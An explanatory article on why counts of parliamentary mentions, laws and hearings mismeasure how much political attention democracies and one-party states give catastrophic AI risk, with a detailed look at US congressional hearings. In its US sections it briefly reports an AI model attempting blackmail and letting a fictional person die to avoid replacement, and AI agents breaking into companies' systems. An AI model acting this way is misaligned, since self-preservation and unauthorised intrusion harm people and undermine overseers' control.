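# Comparing political attention to catastrophic AI risk in democracies and one-party states

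## Political attention, neglectedness and the problem of comparison

Political attention to catastrophic AI risk is the time, agenda space and public statements that people with political authority give to the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Researchers estimate it from public records such as parliamentary debates, committee hearings, ministers' speeches and official plans. These estimates can be used to judge how neglected the risk is, and so how much difference another official, researcher or dollar would make. However, governments' public records differ greatly. A committee in Washington questions witnesses on camera, while a small group of Party leaders in Beijing may discuss the same subject privately and publish a paragraph about it, or nothing. A researcher who counts both records in the same way may therefore measure how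 open each government is rather than how concerned it is about the risk.

A *forum* is a place where political attention becomes visible, such as a committee hearing or the floor of a parliament. A *signal* is one observable act of attention in a forum, such as one hearing or one passage in a government plan. A hearing at which a scientist warns of disaster is a signal because a committee chair chose to give it time, but a newspaper editorial about AI is not, since its writer holds no office.

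### Attention as a scarce resource

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, built a theory of government around the shortage of attention. They worked from records of US congressional hearings, laws, budgets and news coverage between the end of the Second World War and the end of the century. Information, they argue, is not scarce in American politics. Lobbyists, agencies and think tanks supply more of it than anyone can read, and the shortage is in the capacity to attend to it. A person can concentrate on only one thing at a time. An organisation does better, because it can hand problems to committees and agencies that work side by side, but large changes of policy still need the President, Congress or the courts, and those can take up only a few problems at once. So an issue usually gains space at the expense of others, and a warning that would lead to action in a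 quiet year can fail in a crowded one. (Jones and Baumgartner use the word "signal" the other way round, for a change in the world, such as a rise in crime, that a government may or may not notice.)

Jones and Baumgartner's figures on business policy show how growing attention to one issue can reduce another's share. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, the promotion of business (help for small firms, patents, disaster relief) took up around 60% of the days Congress spent on business hearings. Attention to regulation (antitrust, consumer safety, securities) then grew, and by 1969 promotion's share was below 20%. Part of that fall is arithmetic, since shares must add up to 100%, but Jones and Baumgartner also point out that Congress seldom weighs the two kinds of policy against each other, so promotion could lose attention without anyone deciding that it mattered less.

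Room on the political agenda is limited but not fixed. The US Congress held about 1,700 hearings a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, and far fewer after Republicans won both houses. A drop in hearings on one subject may therefore reflect only a drop in hearings overall.

Political attention does not reliably follow the size of a problem. Congressional hearings on the economy rose and fell with public worry about it. But Congress took up poverty in the 1960s, while the poverty rate was falling, and neither hearings nor budgets increased when the rate rose between 1978 and 1982. So a lack of political attention to a risk is weak evidence that the risk is small.

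### What counts as catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through systems acting against their operators' intentions. A great deal of political talk about AI has nothing to do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI under eight headings:

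- under malicious use: criminal activity and AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks
- under malfunctions: reliability, loss of control
- under systemic risks: effects on the labour market, effects on human autonomy

Only biological and chemical risks and loss of control clearly fit the definition of catastrophic AI risk. Cyberattacks fit if they are severe enough. Counts of AI mentions by country do not measure attention to these risks, because a minister can give an entire speech on AI and jobs without mentioning any of them.

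Loss of control is the hardest part to define. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition of Bengio and colleagues, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". It adds that permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction, because people might survive but no longer decide anything. That is the reason to list lasting loss of control separately from mass death. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions from the AI literature and from defence, aviation and nuclear safety, and found none that policymakers could simply adopt.

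Laws draw the line in their own places. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, the model must also have done one of the following:

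- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

California's definition covers much the same routes to harm as the one above, but its threshold is far lower. A very large theft by an unsupervised AI system would qualify, even if it did not cause mass death. Searching legislative records for the phrase "catastrophic risk" will return uses of both definitions.

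### Neglectedness and the 1/R formula

Neglectedness is how little people already devote to a problem, relative to its size. It matters because it helps to predict what additional effort would achieve. A widely used statement of the idea is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours is an organisation that gives career advice; Robert Wiblin published the article there in 2016 and last updated it in 2019. It breaks the value of one more person or dollar into three ratios, which the critical essay *Against neglectedness* sets out roughly as follows:

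- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ one extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. If R is the amount of resources already at work, one extra unit is an increase of 1/R, which is a tenth when R is ten and a thousandth when R is a thousand. Neglectedness is therefore proportional to 1/R by definition. Saying that the value of an extra unit also falls in proportion to 1/R assumes that solvability stays the same as R grows, so that the tenth doubling of effort solves as much of the problem as the first.

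That is what economists mean by logarithmic returns, and the case for expecting them comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, modelled work on a single problem when nobody knows beforehand how hard it is. He then extended the argument to whole areas of work with many separate problems, and Cotton-Barratt gives lobbying for a range of related policy changes as one such area. If B is the total benefit, and a and c are constants, then

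B(R) = a · log R + c

and the value of one more unit is the slope of that curve:

dB/dR = a/R

The benefit from work on an area grows roughly with the logarithm of the effort if the problems range in difficulty over several powers of ten, with about as many in each band, the hard ones are worth no more on average than the easy ones, and people solve the easy ones first. Each new band then takes ten times as much effort to clear as the last and yields roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt tested this on a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under the logarithmic formula, a unit of effort added after 1,000 units should achieve a fifth of what it achieved after 200. When he modelled people working on all the problems at once, as they might if they could not tell easy from hard, it achieved about a quarter.

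He calls the law a first approximation that is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field, and policy on catastrophic AI risk is plausibly near the beginning. He notes that one study of scientific fields found that early returns grew with the square root of resources (R). The return on an extra unit is then proportional to 1/√R, so a problem with a tenth of the resources offers about 3.2 times as much per extra unit, instead of 10 times. Funders also use different curves. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default, but for the charity evaluator GiveWell it used a curve on which the same tenfold gap changes the return per extra unit by a factor of only about 2.4.

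*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* raises the more basic objection that diminishing returns on each problem do not guarantee that the next dollar will do more good on the more neglected of two problems. People may have neglected it because little can be done about it. 80,000 Hours largely accepts this and gives the example of ageing, an enormous problem that few researchers work on, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. The formula compares neglectedness while holding the other two ratios equal, but in practice they seldom are.

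Using political attention as R also assumes that another hour of attention works something like another dollar. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters, and does not count hearings or ministers' speeches. Jones and Baumgartner give a reason to doubt the assumption. Their evidence suggests that American policy mostly stays the same and then changes abruptly, so ten hearings may change nothing and the eleventh may set off a new law. The 1/R curve could still describe the average over many issues and years, but it is a poor guide to what one more hearing would do.

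80,000 Hours insists that the value used for R must concern the same problem as the estimate of scale. The two are easy to mismatch in the case of AI. If the scale estimate covers only a catastrophe but R counts all political attention to AI, including attention to chatbots in schools, the catastrophe will look far less neglected than it is.

### Why a count can be low

Legislative records reveal more about political attention in some systems than in others. If members can vote down a government's bills or bring the government down, ministers have to persuade them, and much of that happens in public, where opponents demand reasons and clerks record the answers. China's national legislature instead ratifies what leaders have already debated and settled elsewhere, so its record shows little beyond the result, though the Party and the state leave other evidence. Jones and Baumgartner "strongly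 suspect" that pluralist systems produce more information than hierarchical ones, but this suspicion grew out of their work on overlapping committees in the US Congress, and they did not test it on one-party states. Democracies also debate some decisions in private, notably in cabinet.

Two imaginary towns, Easton and Weston, must each decide whether to close a swimming pool. Easton's leaders discuss the pool ten times, eight of them at public council meetings. Weston's mayor also discusses it ten times, at meetings with her department heads, and publishes a short note after two of them. Weston's council meets once a year to approve her budget and never mentions the pool. A researcher who counts council debates about the pool finds eight in Easton and none in Weston.

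The obvious fix is to count the mayor's notes as well. Two different signals have *functional equivalence* if they do the same job in their own political systems. A note in which Weston's mayor tells her staff to draw up a plan for closing the pool does the same job as a council motion in Easton. A press release about the pool's history does not, even if it mentions the pool more often. Political scientists have long faced the same choice in comparing how citizens take part in politics. *A note on measuring political participation in comparative research* applies a method of Przeworski and Teune, which lets some of the indicators differ between countries as long as they measure the same thing, and finds it preferable to using identical indicators throughout. The method's weakness is that a researcher who has not said in advance what job a signal must do can find an equivalent for nearly anything.

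With the notes included, the count is still wrong at eight to two, because the leaders of both towns gave the pool equal attention. The rest of the gap comes from *coverage*, the share of a government's real attention that reaches the public record. Coverage is 80% in Easton and 20% in Weston. With those counts, the 1/R formula makes Weston's pool look four times as neglected as Easton's. In general, if coverage is c, recorded attention is cR instead of R, so the formula overstates the value of one more unit of attention by a factor of 1/c.

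A low count can thus have three separate causes, and each calls for a different response:

- **Little attention.** Had Weston's mayor never thought about the pool, the count of zero would have been correct, and there would be nothing to repair.
- **Attention outside the forum counted.** The mayor's two notes were public all along. The researcher was reading the council's minutes, and can fix the error by adding the mayor's office to the list of forums.
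- **Attention that is never published.** The other eight Monday meetings left no public trace, and no amount of further reading will find them. The researcher can only estimate how many there were.

A single zero can also have more than one cause. Weston's council minutes show no discussions because two were noted elsewhere and nobody wrote up the other eight meetings. These causes are easier to separate in the example of the towns than in practice, because the example gives the true number of discussions. Outsiders don't have that number for a real government, so they cannot calculate coverage directly. A new rule or a sudden line in a budget may later show that leaders had been discussing a subject, but seldom for how long or how often.

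## What existing cross-country counts record

The best-known worldwide count of political attention to AI appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, part of an annual series from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its policy chapter counts how often AI is mentioned in legislatures and how many laws refer to it. Neither count was designed to measure neglectedness, but a researcher who wanted a ready-made value of R for dozens of countries would probably start there.

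### Mentions of AI in legislatures

The count is based on searches of legislatures' websites in 75 countries and territories for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language, usually in the minutes or official transcripts of debates. A session in which members bring up AI counts as one mention, whether they do so once or fifty times.

On this measure, total mentions reached 1,889 in 2024, 21.3% more than in 2023 and over nine times the 2016 total. Of these, Spain had 314, Ireland 145 and Australia 123, while 18 of the 75 legislatures had none. From 2016 to 2024, Spain had the most mentions with 1,200, followed by the United Kingdom with 710 and Ireland with 659.

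Stanford HAI does not divide mentions of AI by the number of sessions each legislature held, so Spain's 314 mentions could be a large or small share of its parliament's agenda. A parliament that sits more often, or publishes minutes for more of its meetings, has more chances to record a mention. Spain's count is therefore poor evidence that its politicians worry about AI more than those in other countries.

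The figure for China has a much bigger problem because it is based on only one document, the Report on the Work of the Government, which the premier delivers each year to the National People's Congress, China's national legislature. The compilers disclose in a footnote to the appendix that they searched only this report. They did so because the Congress meets once a year and does not publish full proceedings.

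If one report counts as one session, China can score at most 1 a year, or 9 from 2016 to 2024. In 2024, Spain's parliament averaged about 9 every ten days. If the totals for the whole period (1,200 for Spain and at most 9 for China) were used as R in the 1/R formula, AI would look at least 133 times as neglected in Chinese politics as in Spanish politics. Almost all of that gap could come from differences in what the two legislatures publish.

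The ceiling also hides change over time. A premier could give AI one sentence one year and ten pages the next, and China's score would stay at 1. China contributed at most one of the 1,889 mentions in 2024, and added nothing to that year's growth if the premier also mentioned AI in 2023. The compilers count Hong Kong separately. Its legislature has a searchable transcript, and its score has no such limit.

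The mentions counted for China and Spain come from different kinds of statements. Any member of Spain's parliament can produce a mention by asking a question about AI. In China's work report, the head of the government sets out the government's priorities, so its role is closer to that of a US president's State of the Union address. One mention in the report plausibly reflects more attention than one in a Spanish committee, but the count doesn't measure how much more.

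The compilers do explain what they searched, but only in the appendix. A chart in the main chapter plots China's mentions and laws alongside those of Spain and the United Kingdom with no warning. For public spending on AI, they left China out because the data were too limited, and they described comparison across countries as premature. They should have left out China's mentions too, because a number near zero looks like a finding even though nobody knows the true number.

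Other countries are missing because the compilers could not find publicly accessible databases everywhere. Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam, the other states under communist parties, are not on the list of 75, and neither is the European Parliament. The list does include Andorra, Gibraltar and San Marino, although the chapter's summary describes the 75 as "major countries". The total covers legislatures with open, searchable records, and it provides very little information about one-party states.

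The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has no data series on legislative mentions of AI. Its closest substitute is a count of witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress, and it has no equivalent count for any other country.

### Counts of laws

Laws look easier to compare, since even a secretive government has to publish the rules it expects people to obey. For the 2025 edition of its AI Index, Stanford HAI searched the full text of laws in 116 countries and territories, this time including Cuba and Vietnam. It found that 39 countries had passed a total of 204 laws containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" between 2016 and 2024.

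For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI changed the method. It drew on Digital Policy Alert, a database of governments' digital policies, and covered only the G20 countries. The totals for nine of them changed as follows:

| Country | 2025 edition (laws, 2016–24) | 2026 edition (laws, 2016–25) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
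| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

The second period is a year longer than the first, so with an unchanged method a country's total could fall only if it repealed a law. Yet five of the nine totals fell. Russia went from joint second in the world to a tie with Germany. China's total fell from 4 to 1, so the 1/R formula would make it look four times as neglected without any change in Chinese policy.

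Stanford HAI warns that the numbers may differ because of the new method, but does not explain each country's change. The totals may have changed partly because a keyword search finds laws in which AI is a side issue. For example, the 2025 edition includes a French act that set up a media regulator. The act qualified because a 2024 amendment named AI as a tool the regulator could use, for instance against online piracy. Someone looking for laws about AI would probably leave it out. Such laws cannot fully explain the changes, because Japan's total more than doubled. The new method also did not simply favour democracies over other governments, since the United Kingdom lost four of its ten laws.

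The compilers also warn that a very large law with many separate AI provisions counts only once. This probably lowers the figure for the United States, where Congress puts a good deal of AI policy into its annual defence act. They add that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. The European Union's AI Act, the obvious example, applies across the Union but adds nothing to any country's total, because the EU has no row in either edition's chart.

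### China's administrative rules

The counts also leave out most of China's AI regulation, because the national legislature did not pass it. The 2025 edition includes only laws that a national legislature has passed and that have then been signed, and the 2026 edition counts bills passed into law. China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. Government agencies issued them jointly, without a vote by the National People's Congress. Chinese agencies had already issued rules on recommendation algorithms, and in March 2025 they finalised rules requiring labels on AI-generated content.

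Companies have to follow these rules, but none of them is a law under the AI Index's definition. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI includes the labelling rules in its timeline of the major AI policy events of 2025, under a heading that calls them mandatory, but its chart of laws shows only one for China in ten years.

The definition is reasonable, and it also excludes rules issued by American agencies. But Stanford HAI has a separate chart for those rules and no equivalent for China. In 2024, Congress passed 4 AI-related laws while federal agencies issued 59 AI-related regulations, so most of the activity in the United States also took place outside the legislature.

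The compilers also seem to have applied the definition unevenly. Their sample of laws passed in 2024 includes a Belgian royal decree that created a steering committee on AI, although royal decrees are acts of Belgium's government rather than its parliament. Belgium's total of 18 laws, the fourth highest in the 2025 edition, may include other such decrees. By that standard, the count should probably also include China's rules for generative AI.

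Adding agency rules for every country might well worsen China's position, since the United States would gain 59 items from 2024 alone. It would be more useful to identify the Chinese documents that do the job a statute does elsewhere. The generative AI measures are a good candidate because they set out what companies offering such services must do, but a minor notice from a single ministry is not. This requires judging each document, which a keyword search cannot do. In 2025 the compilers said they hoped to cover regulations in future editions, but the 2026 cross-country chart still contains only bills passed into law.

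### Two other designs

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, an index from Beijing by Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, from patents to public trust. They argue that legal systems differ, so they use the broader definition of legislation and count any document with binding force, including decrees, executive orders and court precedents. They count China's rules on generative AI as legislation. China ranks first in the index and the United States second.

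The compilers work at institutes in Beijing and had Chinese state funding, so readers may suspect them of favouring China. China's higher ranking alone is weak evidence of that, because the same index put the United States ahead a year earlier. Zeng and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the repeal of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The repeal lowered the American score for legislation.

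That explanation points to a more serious problem with using the index to measure attention. Repealing an order takes political attention just as issuing one does, but it lowers a country's score. The index mostly measures what a government has in place, and several indicators are yes or no. For example, a country gets 100 points if it has published a national AI strategy and 0 if it has not. All 40 countries have published one, so this indicator does not distinguish between them.

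One part of the AGILE Index may even be biased in favour of one-party states. Its data on AI incidents come partly from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, which relies on news reports. Zeng and colleagues treat low exposure to incidents as a strength, so a country whose journalists cannot report freely on AI failures would look safer than it is and score higher. The compilers also fill gaps in the data with estimates based on a country's past performance and on correlations between indicators. This is a sensible way to complete a ranking, but it adds no information about what a closed government has been doing.

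The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) describes in prose, without scores, what parliaments in 68 countries have done about AI, including inquiries, resolutions, working groups and debates as well as laws. The Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, updates this tracker every month with information from the parliaments themselves.

Prose descriptions can include details that a count leaves out. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's entry on China covers the annual meetings of March 2025, where some attendees proposed limits on face-swapping and voice-cloning and called for a dedicated AI law. The AI Index's method would omit these proposals and record only a single point for the premier's report. The Union's entry also covers the 2023 measures on generative AI, although it classes them as an administrative guideline and not a legislative act.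 That label understates their importance, but readers at least learn that the measures exist.

The tracker still depends on parliaments for its material, which limits its coverage of countries where the important decisions are made elsewhere. In the May 2026 version, the entry on China covered no meetings after March 2025. The entries also vary in length and detail, so counting the actions in each would bring back the problems that the prose format avoids.

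Its entry on Vietnam shows that one-party states do not always score badly on laws. Vietnam's National Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry in June 2025, with provisions on the risks of AI systems, and a separate Law on Artificial Intelligence that December. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. China's low total therefore reflects its leaders' choice to act through government agencies, at least for now. Vietnam is outside the G20, however, so its new law does not appear in the 2026 edition of the AI Index.

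The Inter-Parliamentary Union also notes that the EU AI Act reduces the need for national laws in member states. Germany's count of four or five laws may therefore be low partly because EU AI rules already apply there.

### Attention to AI and attention to catastrophe

None of these sources counts catastrophic risk separately. The AI Index counts any session in which AI comes up, whatever was said about it. The published figures don't give the subjects of Spain's 1,200 sessions, but the Inter-Parliamentary Union's entry on Spain covers deepfakes, elections, the use of AI in defence, threats in cyberspace and electronic waste from AI. The work on cyberspace and defence might touch on catastrophe, but the entry doesn't mention loss of control or biological weapons. The entry is only a summary, so politicians may still have raised them, but it suggests that Spain, the country with the highest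 count, may have given catastrophic risk very little time.

The AGILE Index comes closer because it includes safety indicators. It records whether countries took part in the international AI safety summits and how many papers their scientists published on AI safety and security. The paper counts measure research activity, not political attention. Taking part in a summit is a political act, but it is a crude measure of concern because a government may attend mainly for trade or prestige.

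Counts of laws have the same weakness. California's Senate Bill 53 deals directly with catastrophic risk, but the AI Index's national totals omit it because a state passed it. Stanford HAI counts state laws separately, and found that states passed 150 AI-related bills in 2025, 20 of them in California. That count gives Senate Bill 53 the same weight as a Utah law that restricts advertising by mental health chatbots.

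Using the AI Index's totals as R for catastrophic risk therefore introduces two opposite errors for China. The broad search phrase makes the risk look less neglected than it is, and the focus on the legislature makes it look more neglected than it is. The two errors might cancel out, but nobody could tell from the totals, which don't show the size of either error.

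## United States: hearings and what they leave out

The US Congress publishes a great deal about what its members say. Hearings are among the easiest signs of political attention to count because they have dates, titles, witness lists and usually transcripts. But a hearing happens only if a particular person decides to hold one, so the count depends partly on who has that power.

### How a hearing comes about

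Congress does most of its detailed work in committees, which are chaired by members of the majority party in each chamber. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), a guide to the November elections by the law firm Jones Walker, lists hearing agendas and subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) among the chair's powers. The chair picks the hearing's subject, title and date. The majority invites most of the witnesses, and the minority usually invites at least one. The chair and the *ranking member*, the most senior member of the minority, make opening statements. The witnesses then speak, and members question them in turn, usually for five minutes each. Members can send further questions in writing, and the committee later publishes a transcript.

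A hearing therefore provides evidence of one chair's decision to spend time on a subject and of individual members' views on it. It does not establish the US government's position, because members often disagree and the President cannot stop a chair, even one from his own party, from holding a hearing.

On 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Republican, held a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026)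 reported that one witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing group Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots". The hearing is strong evidence of Hawley's concern about AI risk, but very weak evidence of the administration's.

A researcher who searched only the technology committees would also have missed the hearing, because Hawley's subcommittee is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

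### Counting witnesses

Stanford HAI measures congressional attention to AI by the number of witnesses at AI-related hearings. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump in 2023 is too large to be an artifact of the method, and it followed the spread of generative AI tools in late 2022. Smaller changes are harder to interpret, because a chair who invites five witnesses instead of three adds two to the count even if the hearing lasts no longer. Like the count of mentions in legislatures, the witness count doesn't show AI's share of the agenda.

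The breakdown by sector compares the Congress of 2017–18 with the one that began in 2025:

| Sector | 2017–18 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 37% |
| Government | 35% | 10% |
| Academia | 26% | 15% |
| Other, including civil society and nonprofits | 26% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses, although "other" is slightly larger. The "other" category matters most for catastrophic risk because it presumably includes witnesses from AI safety nonprofits. But it would also include a witness from a charity concerned with privacy or jobs, so its growth doesn't show that Congress heard more about catastrophic risk.

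The breakdown by subject does not show how much attention Congress gave to catastrophic risk either, because none of its twelve headings is for that subject. The largest are general AI governance, with 113 witnesses from 2017 to 2025, and national security and defence, with 74. The others include finance, energy and education. A witness who warned about AI-designed pathogens could appear under national security, health or general governance, depending on the hearing, so a researcher has to read the transcripts to measure attention to catastrophic risk.

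### The hearing of 25 June 2025

*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of a 100-minute hearing held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which examines competition between the United States and the CCP. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, opened by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead in AI. He spoke about chip smuggling, export controls and stolen technology, and did not mention loss of control over AI.

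Two of the three witnesses raised the risk of losing control of AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the United States was in two races, one with China for economic and military advantage and the other towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He described the second as "humanity against time" and urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that in an artificial test the company's model Claude had attempted blackmail to avoid being replaced. The third witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, was more worried that the United States would be too cautious and fall behind.

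Of the sixteen members whom the transcript lists as present, fourteen spoke, and four of those clearly raised loss of control:

- **Raja Krishnamoorthi**, the ranking Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe. He later asked Clark about a test in which an AI model let a fictional person die to save itself.
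- **Neal Dunn**, a Republican, brought up the blackmail test and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" He then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and another way afterwards.
- **Jill Tokuda**, a Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems. She also asked whether a loss of control "by any nation-state, including our own" could create an independent AI actor. Her time ran out, so she requested written answers.
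- **Nathaniel Moran**, a Republican, said AI systems would soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked how the United States could make use of this while keeping the same capability from China.

Three other members are borderline cases. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many colleagues, but his questions were about data centres and whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI, but seemed to be thinking mainly of autonomous weapons. Ro Khanna, also a Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory outside checks, but did not specify the risks.

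The other seven talked mostly about subjects such as chips, energy and jobs. One of them, the Democrat Ritchie Torres, described superintelligence as a prize, saying that the first country to build it would probably become the century's superpower. A keyword search would count his remark alongside Beall's warning.

Competition with China was the reason for the hearing, and it shaped much of what members said about loss of control. Dunn went from discussing an American model to discussing Chinese ones, and Moran asked which line China must not be allowed to cross. Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda also linked the danger to China, but they explicitly said it applied to American systems too. Some of this framing probably came from the committee's remit, since a committee on China has good reason to connect any subject to China. The transcript does not show whether these members would have raised loss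 of control in a different committee.

That week, Transformer's newsletter article *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the hearing as focused on beating China but with substantive attention to safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks.) The article cited seven members as examples: the four who clearly raised loss of control and the three borderline cases. It is right that concern came from both parties, but it omits how little of the hearing the subject took up.

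Mahnken also told the committee he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on" in China about the risks of AI. He offered no evidence for this, and a lack of televised hearings in Beijing would not be evidence.

### One hearing, several counts

The amount of attention to loss of control in the June hearing depends on what a researcher counts:

| Unit | Clear cases only | With borderline cases |
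|---|---|---|
| Hearings, judged by title | 0 | 0 |
| Hearings in which any member raised it | 1 | 1 |
| Members who raised it | 4 of 14 speakers | 7 of 14 speakers |
| Passages in which members raised it | 5 | 8 |

Counting hearings by title misses everything Krishnamoorthi and the others said, while counting any hearing with a relevant passage treats this one the same as Hawley's, even though loss of control was the main subject of Hawley's and a side issue in this one. The five clear passages, including witnesses' answers, fill about 140 of the transcript's 1,763 numbered lines, or 8%. Adding the parts of Beall's and Clark's opening statements that discuss dangerous AI would raise the share to about 13%.

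Counting passages measures how much was said, but one enthusiastic member can inflate the total. Krishnamoorthi accounts for two of the five passages. Counting members avoids this problem and measures how widely the concern is shared, so it is probably the best single unit for Congress. But only committee members get to speak, and this committee is a small and unusual sample of the House's 435 voting members. A member who cares about the risk but sits on the agriculture committee would not be counted.

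### Attention outside formal hearings

Members of Congress have other ways to raise catastrophic risk, and they used several in 2026. On 16 April, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with outside experts, which is less formal than a hearing. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces an account of it. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill everyone, but he said the government should fund safety research seriously. Other members asked about sexual deepfakes, government data and the climate, so counting the whole roundtable as attention to catastrophic risk would exaggerate that attention. But a researcher who counted only formal hearings would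 miss Crane's question.

Members of Congress can introduce a bill without a committee chair's permission. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Moran, who had asked about uncontrollable AI research a year earlier. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Companies would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop their models, and report serious incidents to the government. The bill signals concern about loss of control more clearly than most hearings on AI, but a count of laws would include it only if Congress passed it.

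Sometimes members want a hearing and cannot get one. On 10 August, Greg Casar and 18 other House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. In their letter, quoted in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), they called advanced AI "a clear risk to the safety and security of the American people" and warned about lost jobs. A count of hearings would not include this request, although it shows that at least 19 members wanted more public discussion of AI.

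The congressional calendar also reduced the number of hearings. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported in September that some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported on 18 September that the House had instead gone home early, with no plans to return until after the November elections. A low number of House hearings that autumn is therefore poor evidence that members had lost interest.

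Some American political attention is also private. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for a closed session on 16 September with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, described private negotiations between three senators over an AI safety bill. Most details came from unnamed sources, although one of the three, Amy Klobuchar, made a statement about the bill. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

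Senators had done much the same in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that the Senate never released a comprehensive public record of them. The 2023 peak of 131 witnesses therefore leaves out some of that year's most prominent discussions of AI. Coverage is probably much higher in the United States than in China, but treating it as 100% would understate American attention.

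A count of congressional hearings leaves out actions by the President, who has far more authority over the executive branch than a subcommittee chair does. On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, President Trump and Speaker Johnson met AI executives privately at the White House, and the executives signed a set of safety commitments. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the signatories. The accord asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety. It is voluntary, though Roll Call reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is an ambiguous signal, because a government may arrange voluntary commitments out of concern about a risk, to head off stricter rules, or both.

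City and state politicians hold hearings too. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, former AI company insiders warned about losing control of AI (Gioino 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). A count of national hearings would exclude it, even though it addressed the risk more directly than most of the June 2025 hearing did.

### When the majority changes

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so Republicans still chaired the committees in the weeks after the election.

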